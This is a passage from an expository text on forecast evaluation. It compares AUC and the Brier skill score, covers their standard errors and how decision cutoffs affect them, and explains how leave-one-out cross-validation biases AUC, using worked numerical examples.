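"Strictly increasing" means that different forecasts must remain different. Rounding and some methods of recalibration can break this rule by creating ties. One of these methods, isotonic regression, merges neighboring forecasts where the share of events falls as the forecast rises, until this no longer happens. Baranovski describes a lender who scores ten loan applicants, five of whom repay. Their outcomes, from the highest score to the lowest, are 1011101000, where 1 means the applicant repaid. The scores rank 20 of the 25 pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.80. Isotonic regression merges the second to fifth applicants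 into one group and the sixth and seventh into another. Four of the five wrongly ranked pairs become ties, and the AUC rises to 0.88.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends drawing ROC curves after this step, because it removes dents caused by a mismatch between scores and event rates. With ten cases, though, such dents are often noise. The method uses the outcomes to decide which scores to merge, so it can never lower the AUC on the same cases, and much of the gain may not carry over to new applicants.

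"Common" means that every case must undergo the same transformation. Suppose that one hospital's model gives 40% to an event and 30% to a non-event, while another's gives 60% to an event and 50% to a non-event. Each model ranks its own hospital's cases perfectly. In the combined data, the first hospital's event (40%) ranks below the second hospital's non-event (50%), so one of the four pairs of an event and a non-event is in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.75. Lowering only the second hospital's forecasts by 20 points raises the combined AUC to 1 without changing the order within either hospital. An AUC computed from several models' forecasts therefore depends on how the models' general levels compare and on how well each model ranks its own cases.

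### No single case has an AUC

A forecast of 30% on a dry day has a Brier score of 0.09, whatever the forecasts for other days. A single forecast has no AUC, because the AUC compares forecasts for wet days with forecasts for dry days.

One can still calculate each case's contribution to the AUC within a given sample. In the ten-case example, an event at 0.8 ranks above four of the six non-events and ties with two, so its share is 5/6. The event at 0.2 ties with four and ranks below two, so its share is 1/3. The AUC is the average of the four events' shares, 17/24. But each share depends on the rest of the sample as well as on the case itself. If the two non-events at 0.8 had received 0.1 instead, the share of the event at 0.2 would rise from 1/3 to 2/3, with no change to its own forecast or outcome.

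The AUC doesn't depend directly on the base rate. Repeating every non-event ten times would repeat every pair ten times and leave the share of correct pairs unchanged, but it would greatly change the uncertainty $q(1-q)$ that the skill score divides by. This makes the AUC convenient for medical studies, in which researchers often recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people even if the disease is rare.

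But the AUC does depend on which events and non-events are in the sample. Kottas and colleagues mention that the comparison group in early studies of a diagnostic test may be healthy volunteers or patients with a similar disease. Healthy volunteers are usually easier to tell apart from the sick, so the same test tends to have a higher AUC with them. Pooling different groups can raise both the AUC and the skill score. The worthless forecasts for Hamill and Juras's two imaginary islands have an AUC of 0.5 on each island and about 0.84 when pooled.

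### Constant forecasts and values below 0.5

If every case has the same forecast, whether that is the base rate, 1% or 99%, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 in any sample that contains both outcomes. The ROC curve has only its two end points, joined by the diagonal. Forecaster A, who always says 30%, therefore has an AUC of 0.5. Forecaster B, who ranks every wet day above every dry one, has an AUC of 1.

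Random forecasts also have an AUC of 0.5 on average, though not in every sample. A forecaster who knows every true probability usually has an AUC below 1, and a skill score below 1 as well. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this forecaster's AUC in a large sample is 5/6, or 0.83, and the skill score is 0.33.

An AUC below 0.5 normally means that the forecasts tend to give higher probabilities to non-events than to events. Reversing their order turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7. Howard (2026) points out in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that a model with an AUC of 0 separates the outcomes perfectly once the user reverses the order of its forecasts. An analyst who finds a value well below 0.5 on a large test set should look for a cause, such as a mistake in coding the outcomes or a predictor that works differently in the new population.

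A low AUC in a small test set may be due to chance. A worthless model tested on 10 events and 40 non-events will have an AUC below 0.40 about one time in six, and reversing its forecasts would then be a mistake. Cross-validation can also push the AUC below 0.5, for a different reason, even when the model does not tend to rank non-events above events in new cases.

### The standard error on a fixed test set

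When a finished model forecasts a fixed set of new cases, the AUC in that set is an unbiased estimate of the model's true AUC, but its random error can be large. For example, 10 events and 40 non-events make 400 pairs. If the pairs were independent, an AUC of 0.75 would have a standard error of only $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/400}$, or about 0.02. But each event belongs to 40 pairs, so a single event with an unusually low forecast can put a tenth of the pairs in the wrong order.

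Hanley and McNeil's formula takes this overlap into account. With $n_1$ events, $n_0$ non-events and an AUC of $\theta$, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_1n_0}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random events both have higher forecasts than one random non-event, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random event has a higher forecast than two random non-events. If pairs that share a case were independent, both would equal $\theta^2$ and only the first term would remain. An analyst can estimate $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the data or use the approximations

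$$Q_1=\frac{\theta}{2-\theta},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

These come from assuming that the scores in both groups follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil tried several other distributions and found that the standard error changed little.

For the example, $Q_1$ is 0.600 and $Q_2$ is 0.643, and the standard error is 0.096, more than four times as large as under independence. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.56 to 0.94, so the model could be barely better than a constant forecast or could rank nearly every pair correctly.

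The number of events matters most when events are scarce. The same formula gives these standard errors for an AUC of 0.75:

| Events | Non-events | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.140 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.090 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.069 |
| 40 | 160 | 0.047 |

Adding 360 non-events to the second row hardly reduces the standard error, because the ten events are still a small sample of all the events that could have occurred. Quadrupling both the events and the non-events halves the standard error.

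Hanley and McNeil's formula is approximate in samples this small. Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, compared it with Bamber's method and a later one by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, which uses the scatter of the individual cases' shares. He drew 5,000 samples for each combination of sample size and degree of overlap between the groups. For continuous scores and at least 25 cases in each group, all three methods gave estimates close to the true standard error. With ten cases in each group, the estimates tended to be too small, especially when the model separated the groups well. When there were many ties because the scores took only a few distinct values, Hanley and McNeil's method usually gave larger estimates than the other two and often overestimated the standard error.

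The ten-case example has many ties, and there Hanley and McNeil's approximation gives 0.18 and DeLong's method 0.16. With either value, an AUC of 0.71 from ten cases is compatible with both a worthless model and an excellent one. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) includes a version of the formula that corrects for ties by subtracting a quarter of the share of tied pairs from $\theta(1-\theta)$, because a tied pair scores one half, which is closer to the average than 0 or 1.

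Intervals of the form "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" can also be unreliable when the AUC is near 1, where the estimates are skewed towards 0.5. In simulations by Kottas and colleagues with 20 events, 20 non-events and a true AUC of about 0.9, three common intervals of this kind, nominally 95%, contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. A better method is to compute the interval for the log odds of the AUC, $\ln[\theta/(1-\theta)]$, and convert its ends back. This interval's coverage was about 95% or slightly higher with equal groups, and it always stays between 0 and 1. For the AUC of 0.75 from 10 events and 40 non-events, it runs from 0.52 to 0.89. The log-odds interval does not exist if the estimated AUC is exactly 1. Hanley and McNeil's approximation then gives a standard error of zero, even though a perfect estimate can arise by chance. With three events and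 seven non-events, random forecasts rank every pair correctly in one sample out of 120 on average.

The bootstrap, which estimates random error by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement, doesn't solve the problem of too few events. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on loan defaults, warns that bootstrap intervals for the AUC become less reliable with six or fewer defaults, or with ties. Six events yield only 462 different resamples, fewer than the 1,000 that analysts commonly draw.

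All these methods also assume that the cases are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a meta-analysis, uses Hanley and McNeil's formula to estimate the uncertainty for studies that report none, and cautions that the estimate may be too small if several lesions come from the same patient.

Differences between models are even harder to establish. Hanley and McNeil calculated the sample size needed to distinguish a true AUC of 0.825 from one of 0.90. If the two models forecast separate sets of cases, each needs 176 events and 176 non-events for a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer are usually enough if both models forecast the same cases, because an unusually easy or difficult sample then affects both AUCs similarly. DeLong and colleagues developed their method for comparing AUCs from the same cases.

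## How the two scores can rank the same models differently

The model with the best AUC may not have the best Brier skill score. In a small sample this can be due to chance, and cross-validation can also make the rankings disagree. But the rankings can differ even in samples so large that chance has no effect. A model may rank cases well but give poor probabilities, and two well-calibrated models may be good at finding different cases. The skill score also depends on the base rate, which matters when the models were tested in different populations.

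### Poor calibration

Suppose two of ten cases are events, and a model gives a probability of 0.7 to both events and 0.6 to all eight non-events. Every event ranks above every non-event, so the AUC is 1. But the squared error is 0.09 for each event and 0.36 for each non-event, so the Brier score is 0.306. Forecasting the base rate of 0.2 for every case gives a Brier score of 0.16, so the model's Brier skill score is $1-0.306/0.16=-0.91$.

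| Forecast for the events | Forecast for the non-events | AUC | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The forecasts with an AUC of 1 differ only in calibration. They all have the largest possible resolution in Murphy's decomposition, so the whole difference in their Brier skill scores comes from the reliability term.

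Which score is more useful depends on whether anyone can recalibrate the forecasts. A user who takes the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6 at face value will act on all ten cases if the cutoff for acting is below 0.6, and on none if it is above 0.7. Unless the cutoff lies between the two, the base-rate forecast leads to decisions that are at least as good. But if there are enough past cases to recalibrate the model, its AUC of 1 is the better guide to how well it could perform.

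Van Calster and colleagues make a similar point with ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model. It had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would reach even the lowest cutoff that clinicians suggested for advanced surgery. The skill score would fall to about −0.9.

The two scores can rank real models differently for this reason. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) predicted breast cancer from the records of a US screening consortium. They trained a standard XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, and a version modified for decisions at a cutoff of 2%.

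| Model | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 |
| Modified XGBoost | 0.591 | 0.0415 |

The modified model ranks women slightly better than the ordinary one, but its Brier skill score relative to that model is −0.58, meaning that its Brier score is 58% higher. A model with an AUC as low as 0.574 can have little skill, so the ordinary model's Brier score of 0.0263 must be close to the base-rate forecast's. In a large sample, a calibrated model cannot score worse than the base-rate forecast, so nearly all of the modified model's extra error comes from miscalibration.

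*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem when predicting whether a language model would answer a test question correctly. The paper scored 492 combinations of a language model and a predictor by the AUC and by Winkler's score, which is related to the Brier skill score and is also 0 for the base-rate forecast and 1 for a perfect one. The XGBoost predictors did worse than logistic regression on Winkler's score, which the paper attributes to calibration.

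### Calibrated models with different strengths

The two scores can still rank models differently after recalibration. Suppose there are 100 cases, 20 of them events, and two perfectly calibrated models. Model X gives ten cases a probability of 1 and the other 90 a probability of 1/9. Model Y gives 50 cases a probability of 0 and the other 50 a probability of 0.4.

| Model | Forecast | Cases | Events |
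|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| X | 1/9 | 90 | 10 |
| Y | 0.4 | 50 | 20 |
| Y | 0 | 50 | 0 |

There are $20\times80=1{,}600$ pairs of an event and a non-event. X ranks 800 of them correctly, because the ten events it forecasts with certainty are above all 80 non-events, and it ties the other 800, so its AUC is 0.75. Y ranks 1,000 pairs correctly, because all 20 events are above the 50 cleared cases, and it ties the other 600, so its AUC is 0.81.

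X has the better Brier score. Its only errors come from the 90 cases with a forecast of 1/9, so its score is $0.9\times\frac19\times\frac89=0.089$, compared with $0.5\times0.4\times0.6=0.12$ for Y. With 0.16 as the reference, the skill scores are 0.44 for X and 0.25 for Y.

Which model is better depends on the user. Suppose a user acts when the forecast probability exceeds $t$, with a loss of $t$ for each needless action and $1-t$ for each missed event. These relative losses make $t$ the right cutoff. The total loss for the 100 cases is then as follows.

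| Cutoff | What the user does with X | Cost | What the user does with Y | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Acts on all 100, 80 needlessly | 8.0 | Acts on 50, 30 needlessly | 3.0 |
| 25% | Acts on 10, misses 10 events | 7.5 | Acts on 50, 30 needlessly | 7.5 |
| 50% | Acts on 10, misses 10 events | 5.0 | Acts on none, misses 20 events | 10.0 |

Y is better for any cutoff below 25%, and X is better for any cutoff above it. A doctor deciding whether to order a cheap and harmless follow-up test would want Y, because it safely rules out half the patients, while a surgeon who operates only when fairly sure would want X.

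The two scores can rank calibrated models differently only if the models' ROC curves cross, as those of X and Y do at a false positive rate of about 0.23. If one curve were nowhere below the other, its model would have no greater loss from errors at any cutoff, so it would be at least as good by both scores. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, note that this relationship between ROC curves and losses holds in general.

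### Both scores as averages of the Youden index

The disagreement between X and Y has a neat explanation in terms of the Youden index, named after the statistician W. J. Youden. For a given cutoff it is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}.$$

$J$, which meteorologists call the Peirce skill score, is 1 if the cutoff separates events from non-events perfectly and 0 if acting on cases at random would do as well. Acting on X's ten certain events gives $J=0.5-0=0.5$. Y's upper 50 cases include every event and 30 of the 80 non-events, so acting on them gives $J=1-0.375=0.625$.

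Baranovski shows that the AUC and the skill score of a calibrated forecast are both built on averages of $J$ over the possible cutoffs, with different weights. Let $s_1<\dots<s_m$ be the different forecasts that a model gives, and let $J_k$ be the Youden index of acting on every case with a forecast above $s_k$. Each forecast has a relative rank $F_k$, which is the share of cases with lower forecasts plus half the share with the same forecast. It also has a true probability $r_k$, the chance of an event among the cases that receive it. Then

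$$AUC=\frac12+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}(F_{k+1}-F_k)\,J_k,$$

and, if the forecasts are calibrated,

$$BSS=\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}(r_{k+1}-r_k)\,J_k.$$

The AUC gives more weight to a cutoff if many cases have forecasts close to it, whereas the skill score does so if the true probability rises steeply across it. X and Y have only one useful cutoff each, so the sums over cutoffs have a single term.

| Model | $J$ | Rise in relative rank | AUC | Rise in true probability | BSS |
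|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | $0.95-0.45=0.5$ | $0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75$ | $1-1/9=0.89$ | $0.89\times0.5=0.44$ |
| Y | 0.625 | $0.75-0.25=0.5$ | $0.5+0.5\times0.625=0.81$ | $0.4-0=0.4$ | $0.4\times0.625=0.25$ |

With only two different forecasts, the rise in relative rank is always a half, so the AUC depends only on $J$, and Y has the higher AUC. The skill score also depends on how far apart the two probabilities are, and X's are more than twice as far apart as Y's.

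The formulas work because each case's true probability is the sum of the steps between successive probabilities, from zero up to its own. $J$ at each step is the share of events above that step minus the share of non-events above it. Adding up the steps, each weighted by its $J$, therefore gives the average true probability of the events minus that of the non-events. The same sum with relative ranks instead of probabilities gives the difference in average rank, which is the AUC minus a half. So the AUC measures how far apart events and non-events are in rank, and the skill score of a calibrated model measures how far apart they are in probability.

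The discrimination slope is the average forecast for events minus the average forecast for non-events. X's forecasts average 0.556 for events and 0.111 for non-events, a slope of 0.44. Y's average 0.40 and 0.15, a slope of 0.25. These slopes match the skill scores because the slope and the skill score of a calibrated forecast both equal $\operatorname{Var}(p)/[q(1-q)]$, where $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is the forecast's variance and $q$ is the base rate. The covariance between a forecast and a yes-or-no outcome is always $q(1-q)$ times the slope, and for a calibrated forecast it also equals $\operatorname{Var}(p)$.

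Without calibration, the slope and the skill no longer match. The model that gave 0.7 to events and 0.6 to non-events has a slope of 0.1 and a skill of −0.91. Exaggerating forecasts can even raise the slope while making the probabilities worse. In the ten cases used to illustrate Murphy's decomposition, the calibrated forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2 have a slope of 0.17. Changing them to 0.99 and 0.01 raises the slope to 0.41, although these forecasts score worse than always forecasting the base rate. Researchers who compare models by the difference between their slopes, a measure called the integrated discrimination improvement, should therefore check calibration first.

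For forecasts that are not calibrated, Baranovski's formula for the skill score has an extra term:

$$BSS=\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}(r_{k+1}-r_k)\,J_k-\frac{E[(p-r)^2]}{q(1-q)}.$$

In the same ten cases, the original forecasts were 0.8 and 0.2, and the event shares were 0.6 and 0.2. The Youden index is $3/4-2/6=0.417$, so the sum is $0.4\times0.417=0.167$. Subtracting the miscalibration penalty of $0.02/0.24=0.083$ leaves a skill of 0.083, as before. The formula for the AUC has no such penalty, so miscalibration that preserves the ranking can lower only the skill score. If the true probability ever falls as the forecast rises, some of the weights are negative and the sum is not a true weighted average.

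The AUC gives equal weight to acting on the top 10% of cases, the top 20%, and so on, while the skill score of a calibrated forecast gives equal weight to every probability cutoff from 0 to 1. With X, every cutoff between 11% and 100% leads to the same useful decision, which is to act on the ten certain events. With Y, only cutoffs below 40% lead to a useful decision, because anyone with a higher cutoff would act on no cases. Y has the better Youden index, but it leads to useful decisions at fewer of the cutoffs that the skill score counts.

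### Different base rates

Consider a medical test that detects 80% of patients with a disease and gives a false alarm for 10% of those without it. Its Youden index is 0.7 and its AUC is 0.85, however common the disease is. Suppose an analyst converts its results into calibrated probabilities for each population. If half the patients have the disease, the probability of disease is 89% after a positive result and 18% after a negative one. If 2% have it, the probabilities are 14% and 0.5%. The Brier skill score is the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the Youden index. The gap shrinks from 0.71 to 0.14, so the skill score falls from 0.49 to 0.10.

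A worse test can therefore have a higher Brier skill score if it is used in a population where the event is more common. A test that detects 70% of events and gives false alarms for 30% of non-events has an AUC of only 0.70. But at a base rate of 50%, its skill score is 0.16, which is higher than the better test's score of 0.10 at a base rate of 2%.

The base rate can also change how the skill score ranks models tested on the same cases. The table adds two models, X and Y, whose true and false positive rates are the same in every population and whose probabilities are recalibrated for each one.

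| Base rate | BSS of the test (AUC 0.85) | BSS of Y (AUC 0.81) | BSS of X (AUC 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

At a base rate of 50%, the two scores rank the models in the same order. As events become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the positive results from the test and from Y, so the higher forecast of each falls. X has no false alarms, so its higher forecast stays at 100%. X overtakes Y on the Brier skill score when the base rate drops below 37.5%, although both models separate events from non-events as well as before.

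Weather forecasts show a similar pattern. Baggio and Muzy trained neural networks to forecast strong wind and heavy rain at stations in southeastern France. Their more successful method forecast the full range of possible wind speeds, then used that to calculate the chance of exceeding a threshold. When they raised the threshold so that the event happened 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, the method's AUC for wind six hours ahead rose from 0.943 to 0.969, but its skill score fell as the events became rarer.

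They explain this with a simplified model in which the weather is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, both normally distributed. As the threshold for an event rises, a forecaster who knows all the true probabilities gets better at separating events from non-events, and the best Youden index approaches 1. The skill score, however, approaches zero, falling roughly as the cube root of the base rate if the predictable part and the noise have equal variance. Extreme events mostly happen when the predictable part is unusually high, but even then the chance of one may be modest.

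In the real data, calibration matters as well as the base rate. A network trained only on yes-or-no outcomes had an AUC of 0.872 for heavy rain six hours ahead, with a base rate of about 0.4%, but its Brier skill score was negative at the rarest thresholds. The method that forecast the full distribution of rainfall had positive skill at those thresholds. Calibrated forecasts can't have negative skill in a large sample, so the first network's probabilities must have been poorly calibrated, probably because it was trained on too few events.

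Some researchers argue that the AUC is misleading for rare events, because a test can have a high AUC and still produce many false alarms. At a base rate of 2%, six out of seven positive results from the medical test are false, despite its AUC of 0.85. These researchers often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve instead, which plots the share of positive results that are correct against the share of events detected. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They argue that the AUC is meant to measure discrimination, and that the area under the precision-recall curve mixes discrimination with the base rate and has no clear interpretation.

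The test can still be useful with a skill score of 0.10, although its AUC of 0.85 doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. Someone willing to act at a 5% risk would treat 114 people out of 1,000, including 16 of the 20 who have the disease. Without the test, they would have to treat everyone or no one.

### Hand's objection to the AUC

In 2009 the statistician David Hand argued that the AUC is not a fair way to compare models, because it measures each with a different ruler. His argument starts from costs. For a calibrated model, as Flores and colleagues set out,

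$$AUC=1-\frac{\bar C}{2q(1-q)},$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost per case when the cutoff is drawn at random from the model's own forecasts and costs follow the rule used for X and Y. Different models give different forecasts, so the average covers different users.

X and Y are an extreme case. In the formula for X, 90% of the weight falls on users with a cutoff of 11% and 10% on users with a cutoff of 100%. The cost per case is 0.089 for the first group and zero for the second, so $\bar C$ is 0.08 and the AUC is $1-0.08/0.32=0.75$. For Y, half the weight falls on users with a cutoff of 0% and half on users with a cutoff of 40%. The cost per case is zero for the first group and 0.12 for the second, so $\bar C$ is 0.06 and the AUC is 0.81. No cutoff appears in both averages, so, read this way, the two AUCs measure the models' performance for entirely different users.

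Hand argues that the costs of missing a cancer or operating needlessly depend on the patients and the treatment, and should not change because the analyst tries another model. He proposed the H-measure, which uses the same distribution of costs for every model and assumes the best cutoff for each cost. The distribution he suggested gives the most weight to cases where the two mistakes are about equally bad.

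Peter Flach and two colleagues replied in 2011 that Hand's reading assumes users set the best cutoff for their costs. If users instead set the cutoff at the forecast of a randomly chosen case, and costs are drawn evenly from the whole range, independently of the cutoff, then the AUC is the same linear function of the expected cost for every model.

Both derivations are correct, and Baranovski reconciles them. The AUC treats all models alike as a measure of ranking, because it always gives equal weight to acting on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. But it treats them differently as an average over users with particular costs, because the same cutoff of 90% might select the top 60% of loan applicants under one model and the top 40% under another. Whether this matters depends on how people will use the forecasts. A clinic that can see a limited and changing number of patients takes them from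 the top of the list, so the AUC suits its decisions. Hand's objection still applies to decisions like that of a patient weighing a 15% risk against the side effects of a drug, who has no reason to set the cutoff at a randomly chosen person's risk.

### Decision cutoffs that nobody uses

The Brier score avoids Hand's objection because it weights all probability cutoffs equally, whichever model it is scoring. But many of those cutoffs may be irrelevant. Melissa Assel and two colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score averages over some cutoffs that no clinician would consider. For example, few people would wait for a 90% risk of cancer before ordering a biopsy.

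Flores and colleagues repeated their simulation, which has a base rate of 20% and includes a sensitive and a specific yes-or-no test. Judging from the scores, the sensitive test detects 95% of events and gives false alarms for 50% of non-events, while the specific test detects 50% of events and gives false alarms for 5% of non-events. Treated as forecasts of 100% and 0%, both tests have an AUC of about 0.73, but the specific test has the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41. The sensitive test is still clearly better for someone with a cutoff of 5%, who minds a missed event 19 times as much as a false alarm.

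Much of the gap between the Brier scores comes from forecasting 100% after every positive result. With calibrated probabilities, the scores would be 0.139 and 0.117. The specific test would still rank first, with a skill of 0.27 against 0.13, so the criticism still holds, but less strongly.

Assel and her colleagues favor decision curves, which plot a model's net benefit against the cutoff. Net benefit counts the events that the user acts on and subtracts the needless actions, weighted by how much they matter at that cutoff:

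$$NB(t)=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{FP}{n},$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives. At a cutoff of 10%, Y has a net benefit of $0.20-0.30/9=0.167$ and X, with which the user acts on everyone, has 0.111. At 50%, X has 0.10 and Y has zero.

Computer scientists developed cost curves for the same purpose. One kind, the Brier curve, plots twice the average cost per case against the cutoff, and the area under it is the Brier score. Millard and colleagues show that decision curves and Brier curves always favor the same model at any single cutoff, because

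$$NB(t)=q-\frac{BC(t)}{2(1-t)},$$

where $BC(t)$ is the height of the Brier curve. Differences arise only when someone combines several cutoffs. A decision curve assumes that a missed event costs the same at every cutoff. A Brier curve assumes that the costs of a missed event and a needless action add up to the same total. Neither need be true. In prostate screening, for example, older men may warrant a higher cutoff both because a biopsy is riskier for them and because they have fewer years of life to gain. Whether one change exactly offsets the other is a medical question that no formula can settle.

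Flores and colleagues proposed the bounded-threshold Brier score, a simple way to leave out irrelevant cutoffs. The analyst chooses a range from $a$ to $b$ that contains the plausible cutoffs and then does the following.

1. Move every forecast below $a$ up to $a$ and every forecast above $b$ down to $b$.
2. Compute the Brier score of the adjusted forecasts.
3. Subtract the Brier score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment.
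4. Divide by $b-a$.

The result is twice the average cost over cutoffs in the range, and it equals the ordinary Brier score when the range is 0 to 1. The factor of two does not affect rankings; the theorem in the paper's main text omits it, but the proof includes it.

For cutoffs from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scores 0.12 and the specific one 0.18, so the order is now what a cautious user would want. The same range reverses the order of X and Y:

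| Range of cutoffs | X | Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0.089 | 0.120 | X |
| 5% to 20% | 0.153 | 0.075 | Y |
| 5% to 40% | 0.145 | 0.135 | Y, narrowly |

The score is proper but not strictly proper, because other forecasts can score as well as the true probabilities. With a range of 5% to 20%, forecasts of 30% and 90% get the same score, because every user in the range would act on either. This makes the score a poor choice if readers will also use the probabilities for other purposes.

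In the breast cancer example, doctors disagree about the risk at which to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, with proposals from 1.66% to 3%. Over this range, the modified XGBoost model had a bounded Brier score 18% lower than the unmodified model's, even though its ordinary Brier score was much worse. Its probabilities were presumably poor mainly at levels that don't affect this decision. The modified model also had the higher AUC of the two, but AUC was not a reliable guide to performance in this range. Two logistic regressions had AUCs of 0.601 and 0.606, higher than either XGBoost model's, but did no better than the unmodified XGBoost model in this range.

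One simulated model is labeled "well calibrated" but cannot be, because its Brier score of 0.17 is worse than the 0.16 that the base-rate forecast would get. The results for the two yes-or-no tests are more reliable, since they don't depend on this model and are easy to reproduce by hand.

Other proposals, such as Hand's H-measure, replace the range of cutoffs with a smooth curve of weights. Flores and colleagues object that practitioners can usually say which cutoffs are too low or too high but struggle to say how quickly the weights should fall off. An analyst could still manipulate the result through the choice of range, because Y wins on any range below 25% and X wins on any range above it. The analyst should therefore choose the range before seeing the scores.

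### Choosing between the rankings

If the two scores disagree, it helps to recalibrate the models on separate data and score them again. If the disagreement disappears, it was due to calibration, and the model with the higher AUC is preferable as long as the recalibration can be kept up to date. If the disagreement remains, a plot of cost or net benefit against the cutoff will show which users benefit from each model. In a small sample, the difference may be noise. With 10 events and 40 non-events, the AUC gap of 0.06 between X and Y is smaller than one standard error.

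The choice of score should then depend on what the forecasts are for. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that users make case by case from decisions that share a fixed budget. They recommend the Brier score or its bounded version when people with different or unknown cutoffs decide case by case. When everyone has the same known cutoff, net benefit at that cutoff is enough. They recommend the AUC for choosing the top cases when the number of places varies. In practice, however, few papers use a proper score such as the Brier score. Flores and colleagues had a language model sort 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and fewer than 15% used one. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and the AUC was the most common at the third, which focused on health.

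In their medical guidance, Van Calster and colleagues review 32 measures and take neither side. They call four things essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot showing the forecasts for events and non-events separately. The Brier score is not among them. They describe the AUC as semi-proper, which means that no forecast has a better expected AUC than the true probabilities, though many do equally well. They also insist that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because usefulness depends on the consequences of mistakes.

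Reporting calibration and discrimination separately makes it easier to see what is wrong with a model, but it does not rank the models. If one model has the better AUC and another the better calibration plot, someone still has to decide how much each matters. For forecasts that many people will read as probabilities, such as the chance of rain, the Brier skill score is the more natural way to choose, because it penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination on one scale.

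Choosing the model with the higher AUC can also be a mistake when the budget is fixed. Suppose Baranovski's lender has money for only three loans. Its model ranked ten applicants in the order 1011101000, where 1 is an applicant who repays and 0 is one who defaults. A second model ranks them in the order 1110001010, which gives it an AUC of 0.72, against 0.80 for the first. But all of the second model's top three repay, while the first model's top three include a defaulter. The first model has the higher AUC because it ranks applicants better further down the list, where the lender makes no loans.

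When the policy is known, Baranovski recommends comparing models by the policy's Youden index, which is the share of events that the policy acts on minus the share of non-events that it acts on. The index is 0.2 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. He also considers an AUC that counts only pairs in which the lender approves one applicant and rejects the other, but warns against ranking models by it. Suppose that the lender approves one applicant, who repays, when using one model, and four applicants, three of whom repay, when using another. The restricted AUC is 1 for the single-approval model and 0.86 for the other, although their Youden indices are 0.2 and 0.4. The single-approval model gets a perfect score because only five pairs count towards it, compared with 14 for the other.

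## Why leave-one-out cross-validation pushes the AUC down

The AUC is easiest to interpret when one model makes all the forecasts, but in leave-one-out cross-validation each forecast comes from a different model, fitted without the case it forecasts. Leaving out an event lowers the base rate in the remaining data, and leaving out a non-event raises it. Most models' forecasts rise and fall with the base rate in their fitting data, so forecasts for held-out events are slightly too low and those for held-out non-events slightly too high. These shifts are tiny, but the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so they can lower it by moving many non-events above events.

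### A constant forecast with an estimated AUC of 0

Suppose that 5 of 20 cases are events, and that the model forecasts the base rate of the fitting data for every new case. Leaving out an event leaves 4 events among 19 cases, so the forecast is 4/19, or 21.1%. Leaving out a non-event leaves 5 events among 19 cases, so the forecast is 5/19, or 26.3%. In the pooled forecasts, every event has a lower forecast than every non-event. All 75 pairs of an event and a non-event are therefore in the wrong order, and the estimated AUC is 0. The true AUC is 0.5, as for any constant forecast.

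With $k$ events among $n$ cases, the held-out forecasts are

$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}\ \text{ for an event}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{k}{n-1}\ \text{ for a non-event}.$$

They differ by $1/(n-1)$. With 1,000 cases that is a tenth of a percentage point, but the estimated AUC is still 0.

Tippett (2010), in the lecture *Pitfalls of cross validation*, used rainfall to explain the effect to seasonal forecasters. Leaving out a wet year lowers the average rainfall of the remaining years, and leaving out a dry year raises it. Across the years, the correlation between that average and the rainfall in the left-out year is exactly −1.

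In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) exploited this with a dummy model that outputs the negative of the base rate in its fitting data. In the example, held-out events get −0.211 and held-out non-events get −0.263. Every event ranks above every non-event, so the estimated AUC is 1, even though these outputs aren't probabilities. The dummy model gets the same estimated AUC on any data set, although it uses no predictors and its true AUC is 0.5.

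When the AUC is near 0, reversing the forecasts would help on a large independent test set, but in leave-one-out cross-validation it may only recreate the dummy model.

### Pooling forecasts from different models

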